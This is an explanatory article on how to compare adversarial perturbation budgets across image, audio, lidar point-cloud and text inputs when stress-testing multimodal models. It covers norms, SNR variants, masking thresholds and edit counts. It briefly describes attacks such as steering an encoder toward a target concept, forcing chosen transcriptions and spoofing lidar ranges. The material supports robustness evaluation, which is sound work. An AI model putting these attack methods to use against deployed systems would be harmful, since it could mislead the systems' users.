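# Making Perturbation Budgets Comparable Across Images, Point Clouds, Audio and Text

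## What a perturbation budget is, and why equal numbers are not equal attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to a model's input to cause a wrong output. Most research concerns image classifiers, where shifting every pixel by an amount few viewers would notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Many newer models take several kinds of input, or modalities, such as images, lidar point clouds (sets of 3D points measured by a laser scanner), audio clips and sentences. Anyone testing such a model must decide how far the attacker may alter each input. This limit is the perturbation budget, written ε_m for modality m.

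Accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without knowing the perturbation budget. Image benchmarks have conventional budgets. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses 8/255 for the small images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for the larger ones in ImageNet, and developers compare their models at those values. Multimodal tests have no such convention, and there is no conversion between pixel values, metres and words.

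### The budget as a set of allowed inputs

The attacker replaces the clean input x with x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. Three norms are common measures of the size of δ. The ℓ0 norm counts the nonzero entries of δ. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. For δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04), these norms are 2, 0.05 and 0.04, respectively.

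A norm and a number ε together define the set of inputs an attacker may use. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a general form of this set, which contains every z in the valid input range whose distance d(x, z) from the original input x is at most ε. The valid range can shrink the set, since a fully white pixel can only get darker.

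The norm determines the shape of this set as well as its size. A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32×3 = 3,072 values, and RobustBench has one leaderboard for ℓ∞ = 8/255 and another for ℓ2 = 0.5. An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Under the ℓ2 limit, the attacker can change a single colour value by 0.5, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ limit allows. Neither set contains the other, so even for images it may make no sense to ask which budget is larger.

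Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the set of allowed perturbations as a formal statement of the attacker's power, and for images they choose it to capture perceptual similarity. Croce and colleagues take their thresholds ε from the literature, on the understanding that no perturbation in the set should change the true label. Both justifications rely on how people perceive images. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the suitable distance and ε can vary greatly with the task. For binary features, counting changes with ℓ0 may be more natural, and for malware the size of the change may not matter as long as the altered program still does harm.

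The earliest argument for a particular value was based on how images are stored. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that 8-bit images discard everything below 1/255 of their range, so a classifier should not respond to a smaller change. Their best-known example uses ε = 0.007 on GoogLeNet, which is the size of the smallest bit after the network converts pixels to real numbers. On a [0,1] scale, the same bit is about 0.004. For handwritten digits they used 0.25, because each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink and people can still read the result. The same paper thus contains two reasonable budgets for images that differ by a factor of about 36.

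For a fixed set of allowed perturbations, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, as Croce and colleagues note. An attack gives only an upper bound, because a better attack may find errors that the first one missed. Certification methods prove a lower bound, which is often far below the true value.

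### Attacks and adversarial training

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. The gradient of the loss L with respect to the input shows, for each entry, which direction makes the model's error worse, and the attack moves every entry by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

A linear model shows why such tiny steps do damage. If it has n input entries and weights of average magnitude w, the attack shifts its output by ε·w·n. The effect grows with the number of entries, while the ℓ∞ norm stays at ε. A 224×224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, but an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 doesn't account for that difference.

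Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves the result back to the nearest point in the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that other attacks that use only gradients would do little better.

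PGD can still fail badly. Croce and Hein trace failures to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish numerically when a model is very confident. Dividing one CIFAR-10 model's outputs by a constant made the attack far more effective, even though the division changed none of the model's decisions. Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They tested it on more than 50 published models. For all but two, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10%.

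It remains the standard tool for RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *VanillaBench* (2026) uses it and reports robust accuracies of 27–64% for robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and 26–64% for ImageNet models at 4/255. The two ranges are similar, but the attacks on the ImageNet models could change each pixel only half as much, and the images were much larger.

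These gradient steps don't apply directly to words, because there are no values between one word and another. Attacks on text search over replacement words instead. If AutoAttack is used on the image and a substitution search on the sentence, the upper bound on robustness may be much looser for the text, which will then look more robust than it is. Continuous inputs have a milder form of the same problem. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that also take other inputs, found that a larger budget did not always produce a stronger attack. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so the best possible attack cannot get weaker as the budget grows, and the irregularity must come from the optimization.

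Adversarial training turns the attack into a defense. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two layers, where θ stands for the model's parameters and S for the allowed set:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum finds a damaging perturbation, and the outer minimum fits the model to withstand it. In an early version of this training, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. S is part of the training objective, so the defense is fitted to a particular budget. The relative robustness of two defenses can therefore change with the budget, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found for image classifiers alone.

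### Which inputs the attacker may touch

With several modalities, the budgets do not describe the attacker fully. It also matters whether the attacker can use them together.

A single-source adversary can change only one modality. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) define its attack as the perturbation of input i that maximizes the loss within ‖δ‖ ≤ ε while all other inputs stay clean. They study this case because sensors without a physical connection rarely fail at the same moment. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019) had earlier studied corruption of a single input, and left attacks mostly to later work. Yang and colleagues found that an attack on one modality could outweigh two clean ones.

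An all-source adversary may perturb every modality at once, each up to its full budget. *Push-Pull* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attacked a system that uses sound and video to decide whether a person is speaking. The audio perturbation had to satisfy ‖δ_a‖ ≤ ε_a and the video perturbation ‖δ_v‖ ≤ ε_v. Setting either budget to zero gives a single-source attack. At one setting, the attack on video alone reduced the system's mean average precision from 100% to 77%, and the joint attack reduced it to 65.2%.

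A budget-split adversary divides one total budget among modalities. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, write the constraint as ‖δ_m‖ ≤ w_m·ε_m, where the weights w_m add to 1. Putting all the weight on one modality gives a single-source attack, and splitting it evenly between two gives each half of its own budget, ε_m.

For the same ε_m, a budget-split adversary can carry out any attack that a single-source adversary can, and an all-source adversary can carry out any attack that either of them can. True robust accuracy therefore falls or stays level from the single-source test to the budget-split test to the all-source test. A single-source test can run with budgets in unrelated units, which become a problem only when someone compares the results. A budget-split test needs an exchange rate between the units before it can run,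 because the attacker trades image perturbation for audio perturbation.

### 8/255 on four inputs

Suppose an attacker has the same budget, ℓ∞ = 8/255 (about 0.031), for each of four inputs. The first is an image of 224×224 pixels in three colours, scaled to [0,1], with a root-mean-square (RMS) value of 0.5. The second is a 10-second audio clip, sampled at 16 kHz and scaled to [−1,1], with an RMS value of 0.1. The third is the point cloud of a car 4.5 m long, centred and scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1. The fourth is a sentence of 20 words.

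| Input | What 8/255 permits | ℓ2 norm of the full perturbation | ℓ2 norm of the clean input | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 8 of 255 levels on every colour value | 12.2 | 194 | 24 dB |
| Audio clip | 1.6% of the full range on every sample | 12.5 | 40 | 10 dB |
| Car point cloud | about 7 cm along each axis for every point | depends on the number of points | depends on the points | depends on the points |
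| Sentence | nothing meaningful | none | none | none |

The image has 150,528 values and the clip has 160,000 samples. If every entry changes by the full ε, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is ε times the square root of the number of entries, or 12.2 for the image and 12.5 for the clip. The two attacks are practically the same size in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

The signals themselves differ in size. The image has an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 × 388 = 194, and the clip has one of 0.1 × 400 = 40. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels, is 20·log₁₀ of the ratio of the signal's RMS value to the perturbation's. It is 24 dB for the image and 10 dB for the audio, and the 14 dB gap is a factor of five in amplitude. To give the clip an SNR of 24 dB, a tester would have to lower the audio budget to about 0.0063. For a quieter clip with an RMS value of 0.01, a perturbation at the original 8/255 would have about three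 times the recording's RMS value.

These figures assume the attacker uses the whole budget on every entry. The actual perturbation can be smaller, for instance because a pixel already at maximum brightness cannot get brighter.

Even on images, where the 8/255 budget comes from, it does not guarantee that a perturbation is invisible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured perturbations at this budget with LPIPS, a learned score of visual difference that is zero for identical images. The mean score was 0.067, compared with 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy and 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop. On a minority of images, the perturbation was perceptible on close inspection.

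For the car, one unit of the scaled cloud is about half the car's length, or 2.25 m, so a budget of 0.031 is 7 cm. A point shifted by the full budget along all three axes moves about 12 cm. For a scan of a mug 10 cm across, the same budget would be 1.6 mm. Scaling to a unit sphere removes the object's size from the data, so the budget no longer corresponds to a fixed physical distance.

A sentence has no numeric scale for measuring small changes. A program may store each word as an index into a vocabulary, but adding 0.031 to an index does not produce another word. An attacker could perturb the vectors that the model computes from the words, but the result would generally not match any sentence that someone could type. A text budget can instead count replaced words, though replacing one word in a 20-word sentence already changes 5% of the input.

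Published tests still often use equal numbers. Like any choice of budgets, this sets an exchange rate between modalities, whether or not the researchers intended one. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ℓ∞ budgets to six modalities, and *RLBind* (2025) does so for four. *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022) sets one ℓ2 budget for audio and video. Other researchers choose a separate value for each modality, and their choices vary widely. Yang and colleagues allow 8/256 on video frames, 0.8 on audio features and one replaced word per sentence. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) allows changes to 10% of tokens in text and a budget of 0.01 for audio. Chen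 and colleagues made the audio budget a thousand times smaller than the visual one, aiming to make both perturbations imperceptible.

### What the comparison is for

Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for testing robustness: to defend a system that someone will attack, to estimate worst-case behaviour in an unpredictable environment, and to measure how far machines remain from human abilities. They argue that the reason for testing should inform the method. It should also inform the exchange rate between modalities, although a slightly different division of reasons is useful there.

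If the aim is to predict what a real attacker can do, each budget should follow from the attacker's access and means. Someone who can play sounds near a microphone but cannot reach the camera has a large audio budget and an image budget of zero, which cannot be worked out from the two signals alone. Whether a change is noticeable matters only if someone is there to notice it. For the car, a 7 cm budget is realistic only if some device or object could displace lidar points that far.

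A developer may instead want to diagnose which input the model is sensitive to, in which case the attacker's capabilities don't matter. The developer needs a unit of change that treats the signals alike by some stated rule. Zhang and colleagues use a relative budget, ε_m = λ·‖x_m‖, which allows each modality the same fraction λ of its own norm. They apply it to the features that the model's encoders produce, but the rule also works on raw signals. In the running example, 8/255 corresponds to λ ≈ 0.06 for the image and λ ≈ 0.31 for the audio clip, so a test with equal numbers allows the audio a relative change about five times as large. The diagnosis holds only for the chosen unit, since a model can be more sensitive to audio per unit of relative norm but less sensitive to it per decibel of audible noise.

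Budgets need not match across modalities to rank defenses, provided every defense faces the same allowed sets and the tester reports each modality separately. For example, the tester can allow a change of 8/255 on the image and one replaced word in the sentence. The budgets should match the robustness claimed for the defenses. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense claimed to be robust up to an ℓ2 norm of 1.5. An adversarial example with an ℓ∞ norm below 0.1 may be informative about that defense, but it does not disprove the claim. The relative sizes of the budgets matter again once the tester averages the modalities into a single score or lets the attacker split one budget among them. The ratio of the audio budget to the image budget then acts as a weight, and a defense that mainly protects the audio can rise or fall in the ranking as that ratio changes.

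## Measuring a perturbation in each modality's own units

Testers have to measure a perturbation within its own modality before they can convert a budget to another modality. Researchers use several measures for each kind of input, and which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the measure used. Audio papers also sometimes use the same name for different formulas.

### Images

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are popular partly because they are easy to enforce. When a perturbation δ exceeds the budget, PGD clips each entry to the range from −ε to ε for ℓ∞, or scales the whole of δ down to length ε for ℓ2. Neither norm depends on the image's content, although the same noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel.

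How much a change in ε matters depends on where ε lies in the attack's range. In *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested image budgets from 1/255 to 32/255. Their attack alters an image until ImageBind, an encoder that maps several modalities to vectors in one shared space, gives it nearly the same vector as a picture of a tiger. An image generator then works from that vector. On ImageNet photographs, the share of generated images that a classifier labelled as tigers was 23% at 1/255, 76% at 4/255, 93% at 8/255, 98% at 16/255 and 99% at 32/255. Quadrupling the budget from 1/255 to 4/255 therefore raised this attack's success rate by 53 percentage points, while quadrupling it from 8/255 to 32/255 raised it by only 6.

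Budgets also vary with the attacker's access to the model. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, which introduces an attack called PTA, uses 8/255 when the attacker can compute gradients and 16/255 when the attacker can only send queries. The larger budget partly makes up for the lack of gradients, so success rates from the two settings are not comparable.

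A patch attack replaces one region of an image, and its budget is the share of the image that the region covers. A 50×50 patch in a 224×224 image covers 5%. Inside the patch the attacker can use any pixel values, so the ℓ∞ norm can be as high as 1 and the ℓ2 norm can reach √7,500 ≈ 87, about seven times the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation that changes every pixel value in the image by 8/255. Area doesn't account for what lies under the patch. A patch on a background wall leaves the object in view, but the same patch on a distant pedestrian could cover the whole person, which would put the correct label in doubt.

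Two other measures try to follow visual similarity more closely. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images window by window and averages the results. For a window with means μ_x and μ_y, variances σ_x² and σ_y², and covariance σ_xy, the formula is:

SSIM = [(2μ_xμ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)]

The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values in [0,1]. Identical windows score 1. Suppose a window has a mean of 0.5 and an attacker changes every value in it by exactly 8/255. If the attacker brightens all the values, SSIM is 0.998. If the signs are random, SSIM is 0.99 on a textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2, but 0.48 on a flat window. All three perturbations have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. SSIM therefore reflects that the same noise is easier to see on a smooth region, such as sky, than on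 a textured one, such as gravel. However, testers often compute SSIM on greyscale images, where it doesn't detect colour changes that leave brightness unchanged.

LPIPS, the learned score from the first section, passes both images through a pretrained network and takes the weighted squared difference between their internal features at several layers, averaged over positions and summed over layers. It is sensitive to small shifts, which is why the two-pixel crop in that section scored high. Because LPIPS is a neural network, an attacker who has its gradients can search for changes that it scores too low.

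SSIM and LPIPS are harder to use as budgets than the norms, because no simple operation like clipping brings an image back below an LPIPS threshold. Testers therefore tend to run the attack under a norm and report the similarity afterwards. That score describes only the perturbations that one attack found, so it does not limit what another attack may do.

### Audio samples and spectrograms

Digital audio is a list of samples, and an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each one. The budget's numerical value depends on the storage format. In 16-bit audio, samples are integers from −32,768 to 32,767, but many programs rescale them to [−1,1]. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of a defense for speech recognition, starts its attacks at an ℓ∞ limit of 500 and lists limits of 400 and 100 from earlier work. These values make sense only on the integer scale and correspond to about 0.015, 0.012 and 0.003 on [−1,1].

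*WaveGuard* describes a distortion of 500 on the integer scale as fairly perceptible, but not loud enough to mask the original completely. Many later budgets are near or far above that level. The PTA paper allows 0.01. Biolková and Nguyen (2022), in *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, use 0.05 and 0.1, Dou and colleagues go up to 0.5, and *SoundBreak* uses 0.3 to 1.0. The audio budgets, from 0.003 to 1.0, span a factor of more than 300, whereas the image budgets of Dou and colleagues span a factor of 32. The running example's 8/255 is 1,028 on the integer scale, about twice the level *WaveGuard* describes.

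Rescaling can also happen after the attack. In *SoundBreak*, the software adds the perturbation and then divides the whole waveform by its largest absolute value so that it fits in [−1,1]. Suppose a quiet clip peaks at 0.1, the attacker adds up to 0.3, and the sum peaks at 0.4. Dividing by 0.4 multiplies everything by 2.5, so the perturbation reaches 0.75 at the model's input. The ratio of speech to perturbation stays the same, but ε no longer limits the perturbation's size at the model's input.

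Many audio models first turn the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid that gives the energy in each frequency band at each moment, usually on a logarithmic scale. Some attacks apply the ℓ∞ limit to these values instead of the waveform. Adding 0.1 to the natural logarithm of a band's power multiplies the power by about 1.1, whether the passage is loud or nearly silent. A spectrogram budget therefore allows more absolute change where the recording is loud, while a waveform budget allows the same change everywhere. The unit again depends on preprocessing, since a budget of 0.8 lets power change by a factor of about 2.2 if the features are natural-log power, but permits a shift of 0.8 standard deviations if they are rescaled to unit variance. Yang and colleagues' budget of 0.8 on audio features can't be converted to decibels unless we know how the features were preprocessed.

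An altered spectrogram may not match any waveform, because neighbouring time frames overlap and must be consistent on the samples they share. Even when a matching waveform exists, a perturbation's size in one representation is a poor guide to its size in the other. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, warn that a perturbation appearing small in one form of the input can become salient in another.

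### Decibels and the two signal-to-noise ratios

A fixed ℓ∞ budget treats a whisper and a shout alike. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, instead measured the perturbation relative to the recording:

dB(x) = max_i 20·log₁₀(x_i)
dB_x(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

This measure compares peaks, so a perturbation whose loudest sample is a tenth of the recording's loudest sample scores −20 dB. As printed, the formula is undefined for negative samples, which make up about half of a waveform. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (2020) restates it with the absolute value |x_i|, which is surely what was intended.

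Carlini and Wagner made the DeepSpeech speech recognizer transcribe recordings as phrases of their choice. They tried ten target phrases on each of 100 recordings and succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of −31 dB, which they compare to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval ran from −15 to −45 dB. For a clip that peaks at 0.8, these limits correspond to perturbation peaks of 0.14 and 0.0045, a ratio of about 32.

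These figures measure the smallest perturbations the attack could find, so they are not budgets. The attack starts with a loose limit on dB_x(δ), finds a perturbation that works, tightens the limit and repeats until it finds no further solution. The result depends on the task. Each extra character in the target phrase required about 0.1 dB more distortion, and starting from classical music instead of speech raised the mean to −20 dB. A better loss function lowered the mean for speech to −38 dB, although those examples were guaranteed to work only with a simpler method of decoding the transcript. An audio budget of −31 dB would therefore reflect the average difficulty of one attack on one 2018 model.

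Peak level also doesn't reflect duration, so a single click and ten seconds of hiss have the same peak if their largest samples match. One loud event in the recording also raises the permitted perturbation for the whole clip. If a door slams at 0.8 in a clip where the speech peaks at 0.1, the limit is 18 dB higher than it would be without the slam.

The signal-to-noise ratio is meant to avoid these problems by using the energy of the whole signal. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, define it as 20·log₁₀(‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂). Xie and colleagues write 10·log₁₀(‖x‖₂²/‖δ‖₂²), which is the same quantity. Biolková and Nguyen use "SNR" for 20·log₁₀(‖x‖∞/‖δ‖∞), a ratio of peaks that equals Carlini and Wagner's measure with the sign reversed.

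If the ten-second clip from the running example peaks at 0.8 and the attacker again changes every sample by 8/255, the peak ratio is 20·log₁₀(0.8/0.0314) ≈ 28 dB, while the RMS ratio from the first section is 10 dB. The 18 dB gap comes from the recording, whose peak is eight times its RMS value of 0.1. In general, the gap is the recording's peak-to-RMS ratio minus the perturbation's, both in decibels. For a pure-tone perturbation, whose peak is 3 dB above its RMS value, the gap would be 15 dB.

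Comparing reported SNRs without checking their definitions can put two attacks in the wrong order. Biolková and Nguyen's attack has a mean ℓ∞ norm of 0.028 and a mean SNR of about 29 dB, while Xie and colleagues limit theirs to an SNR of 20 dB, which suggests a much louder perturbation. But on the example clip, changing every sample by ±0.028 gives an RMS-based SNR of only 11 dB. The RMS-based SNR of Biolková and Nguyen's attack would be higher if many samples changed by less than the maximum, but the reported 29 and 20 dB aren't enough to tell which attack is louder.

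Researchers also mix up the two definitions. Olivier and Raj, whose SNR uses ℓ2 norms, write that Carlini and Wagner report SNRs between 30 and 40 dB. That range fits the means of 31 and 38 dB above, which are peak ratios.

Olivier and Raj's paper contains a second trap for anyone who wants to set an ℓ∞ budget from an SNR. They choose a target SNR and derive a separate ℓ∞ limit for each recording, which they print as ε = ‖x‖₂/SNR. Two steps are missing. The SNR is in decibels, so it first has to become a plain ratio, R = 10^(SNR/20). The number of samples, d, also has to enter the formula, because a perturbation of ±ε on every sample has an ℓ2 norm of ε√d. The full conversion is:

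ε = ‖x‖₂ / (R·√d)

For the example clip, ‖x‖₂ is 40 and d is 160,000. At 20 dB, R is 10, and the budget is 40/(10 × 400) = 0.01. Without √d, the budget would be 4, which is no limit because samples in [−1,1] can't differ by more than 2. Olivier and Raj know that the ℓ2 norm grows with recording length, and they describe the SNR as normalized by length, so the √d is probably implicit in their notation. Copying the printed formula into code without adding √d would still produce a meaningless test. With the full formula, the SNR is always at least the target, and it is higher if the attack changes some samples by less than ε.

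The SNR also depends on which part of the recording it covers. Xie and colleagues perturb a three-second window and compute the ratio over that window. If the example clip had equal energy throughout, a three-second perturbation at 20 dB would have an SNR of about 25 dB over all ten seconds. A short burst can therefore pass a whole-clip limit while being much louder than an evenly spread perturbation could be.

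*SoundBreak* uses another variant, the scale-invariant SNR, which splits the perturbed recording into a part proportional to the clean one and a remainder, then compares their energies. A change in volume alone leaves no remainder, so making the whole clip 50% louder does not count as a perturbation, although ordinary SNR would put it at 6 dB. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), a study of attacks that use vocal masks, uses the formula 10·log(S(x₁)/S(x)), where S is sound intensity and x₁ is the adversarial audio. As written, this formula compares the altered recording with the original, so added noise gives a small positive number. The paper describes negative values, which would make sense if x₁ were the perturbation alone or if the attack made the recording quieter.

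| Measure of the same ±8/255 perturbation | Where it appears | Value for the example clip |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the signal over peak of the perturbation | Biolková and Nguyen | 28 dB |
| Peak of the perturbation over peak of the signal | Carlini and Wagner | −28 dB |
| ℓ2 norm of the signal over ℓ2 norm of the perturbation | Olivier and Raj; Xie and colleagues | 10 dB |
| Scale-invariant SNR, if the perturbation is uncorrelated with the speech | *SoundBreak* | 10 dB |
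| Intensity of the altered clip over intensity of the original | *Audio Adversarial Examples*, read literally | +0.4 dB |

### Measures of audibility

Xie and colleagues prefer SNR to an ℓp norm because hearing responds more to energy than to the size of individual samples. But energy alone is a rough guide, since the ear's response also depends on frequency and timing. A loud sound masks quieter ones at nearby frequencies, and for a short time before and after it. A psychoacoustic model uses masking to estimate how much energy an added sound could have at each frequency without becoming audible.

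*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) turns the estimate into a budget. It divides the recording into short time frames f and frequency bins k and computes a masking threshold θ_x(f,k) for each combination. If D is the transform that converts the perturbation to the same grid, the size of δ is:

max over f and k of |(Dδ)_{f,k}| / √θ_x(f,k)

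This is an ℓ∞ norm in which each entry has its own unit. A limit of η on this norm corresponds to a budget of Δ = 20·log₁₀(η) decibels. At Δ = 0 the perturbation can reach but not exceed the estimated threshold of audibility, and at Δ = −6 it can reach at most about half the threshold amplitude everywhere.

Other papers use the threshold less strictly. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), a method for protecting recordings from speech synthesis, adds a penalty to its objective equal to the amount by which the perturbation exceeds the threshold, averaged over frequencies. An excess of 20 dB in one of 100 frequency bands adds the same penalty as 0.2 dB in all of them, though a listener would be more likely to notice the first. The method models masking across frequencies but not over time. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) raises the threshold by 0, 10, 20 or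 40 dB and combines it with an ℓ2 budget on the spectrogram. At 40 dB, a perturbation may have a hundred times the threshold amplitude, so "psychoacoustic" then describes how the noise is distributed but doesn't imply that it is inaudible.

An SNR budget can count two attacks as equal when a masking budget allows one and excludes the other. Olivier and Raj, for example, omit the results of a masking-based version of Carlini and Wagner's attack because it needs as large a perturbation by SNR as the original and only makes the noise harder to hear. A weakness of masking thresholds is that they assume a playback level and an average listener. Human detection studies, covered in a later section, can test whether people miss the noise.

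*SoundBreak* measures distortion with LPIPS, an image metric, by treating the spectrogram as a greyscale picture. Five of its seven attacks score between 0.06 and 0.08, which the paper presents as small perceptual distortion. For the same attacks, the scale-invariant SNR lies between about −1.8 and 0.6 dB, so the noise has roughly as much energy as the recording. By default, the optimization starts from a recording of ringing bells. Images attacked at 8/255 also averaged an LPIPS score near 0.07, but at that budget the SNR is about 24 dB for a picture like the running example's. LPIPS is therefore not a common unit for images and audio, because it gives similar scores to faint pixel noise and to sound about as loud as the original.

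### Point clouds

The most direct measure for a point cloud is how far each point moves, which depends on the choice of norm. A limit on each coordinate, like the car's 7 cm, allows longer moves diagonally, while a limit on straight-line distance is the same in all directions. The size of an attack also depends on how the displacements of the points are combined. If one attack moves a single point in a cloud of 1,000 by 1 m and another moves every point by 1 cm, the first is a hundred times larger by largest displacement, but the second is ten times larger by average displacement.

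Displacement also requires each altered point to have a known original. This fails if the attacker adds or removes points, and it can mislead even when the number stays the same, because a cloud is a set and most models ignore the order of its points. Two common measures instead compare each point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. For a clean cloud P and an altered cloud Q, the Chamfer distance is:

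CD(P,Q) = average over p in P of min_q ‖p − q‖² + average over q in Q of min_p ‖q − p‖²

The Hausdorff distance takes the same nearest-neighbour distances, without squaring them, and returns the largest one found in either direction.

A cloud of three points illustrates the difference between the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances. Points A, B and C lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2 m. If C moves 0.3 m sideways, its nearest neighbour in the original cloud is 0.3 m away, while A and B still have exact matches. The mean squared nearest-neighbour distance is 0.3²/3 = 0.03 m² in each direction, and adding the two gives a Chamfer distance of 0.06 m². The Hausdorff distance is the largest nearest-neighbour distance, 0.3 m.

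| Change | Largest displacement | Chamfer distance | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C moves 0.3 m sideways | 0.3 m | 0.06 m² | 0.3 m |
| All three points move 0.3 m sideways | 0.3 m | 0.18 m² | 0.3 m |
| C moves onto B | 1 m | 0.33 m² | 1 m |
| A and C swap places | 2 m | 0 | 0 |

When all three points move, the Chamfer distance triples and the Hausdorff distance stays the same. When A and C swap places, both distances are zero even though two points have moved 2 m, which is correct for a model that ignores order. When C lands on B, every point in the altered cloud has an exact match in the clean one, so a one-way Chamfer distance from altered to clean would be zero even though a third of the shape has disappeared. This is why the distance needs to be measured in both directions.

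Papers differ on whether to square the distances and whether to add or average the two directions, so a Chamfer budget needs to be stated with its formula. Without squaring, the first row would be 0.2 m instead of 0.06 m². Squared Chamfer distance also grows with the square of the object's size. Scaling the 4.5 m car back up from the unit sphere multiplies Hausdorff distances by 2.25 and squared Chamfer distances by about 5.

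The Chamfer distance averages over points, so it can be small even when a few points are conspicuous. If an attacker adds one point 1 m away from a car made of 1,024 points, the Chamfer distance is about 0.001 m². Shifting every point by 2.2 cm gives about the same value, provided each point's nearest neighbour is still its own original. The Hausdorff distance reflects the stray point, but it does not increase if a thousand more are added at the same distance. Neither measure accounts for the object's surface, although moving points outward from a door panel makes it bulge and sliding them the same distance along the panel leaves its shape intact.

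For added or removed points, the budget is usually a count or a share of the object's points. In real scans, a fixed count lets an attacker change a much larger share of a distant object, because distant objects return few points. Removing 20 points takes away 2% of a nearby car with 1,000 points but two thirds of a distant one with 30. Neither budget limits where points can be added, so testers also need a limit on position.

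Another approach allows only movements that match the way a lidar sensor works. The sensor sends pulses in known directions and measures how long each takes to return. If o is the sensor's position, u the direction of the pulse and r the measured range, the point lies at o + r·u. An attacker who interferes only with the timing changes only r, which moves the point along the laser ray. The budget then limits the change in r, and the attacker controls one number per point instead of three.

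For the car, a 12 cm shift along the ray requires a timing change of 0.8 nanoseconds. If the car is 20 m away, a 12 cm shift sideways requires the pulse to come from a direction 0.34° off, which a timing change can't produce. Applying the restriction requires the original scan, because centring and rescaling an object discards the sensor's position. The section on physical causes covers lidar spoofing, including whether real equipment can cause a given shift.

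### Text

Text budgets count edits. The usual character-level measure is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. It captures typing errors well but changes in meaning poorly. Changing "The drug is not safe" to "The drug is now safe" takes one substitution, as does a misspelling that every reader would overlook.

Word-level budgets limit the number or share of words replaced. The PTA paper allows 10% of tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes. In a 20-word sentence where each word is one token, that is two words. In a nine-word sentence, it is 0.9 of a word, so whether the attacker gets one replacement or none depends on the rounding rule. In a five-word sentence, rounding up lets the attacker replace one word, which is 20% of the input. Models also split words into tokens differently, so the same sentence can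 have different budgets in two models.

A limit on the number of replaced words would still let the attacker replace "safe" with "lethal". Attacks therefore usually restrict the replacements too, for instance to a set of synonyms for each word. This makes it possible to count the attacker's options. If each word in a 20-word sentence has 10 permitted synonyms, there are 200 altered sentences with exactly one replacement (20 words × 10 synonyms), 19,000 with exactly two (190 pairs of words × 100 combinations of synonyms), and 1.14 million with exactly three.

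Allowing a second word replacement doubles the budget and multiplies the options by 95, and there is no budget between one word and two. By contrast, an image tester who finds 8/255 slightly too weak can try 9/255. Suppose a model's accuracy is 75% with one replacement and 45% with two. No whole number of replacements would then match an audio attack that leaves 60% accuracy. The problem is worst for captions, commands and short questions, because each replacement changes a larger share of a short text.

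An advantage of small text budgets is that a tester can try every option. With 200 possible sentences, 200 runs of the model give the exact worst case for that input. For 1,000 test sentences at two replacements, the same check takes 19 million runs, which is feasible for a small classifier but takes a lot of compute for a large model. With larger budgets, testers have to use a search instead.

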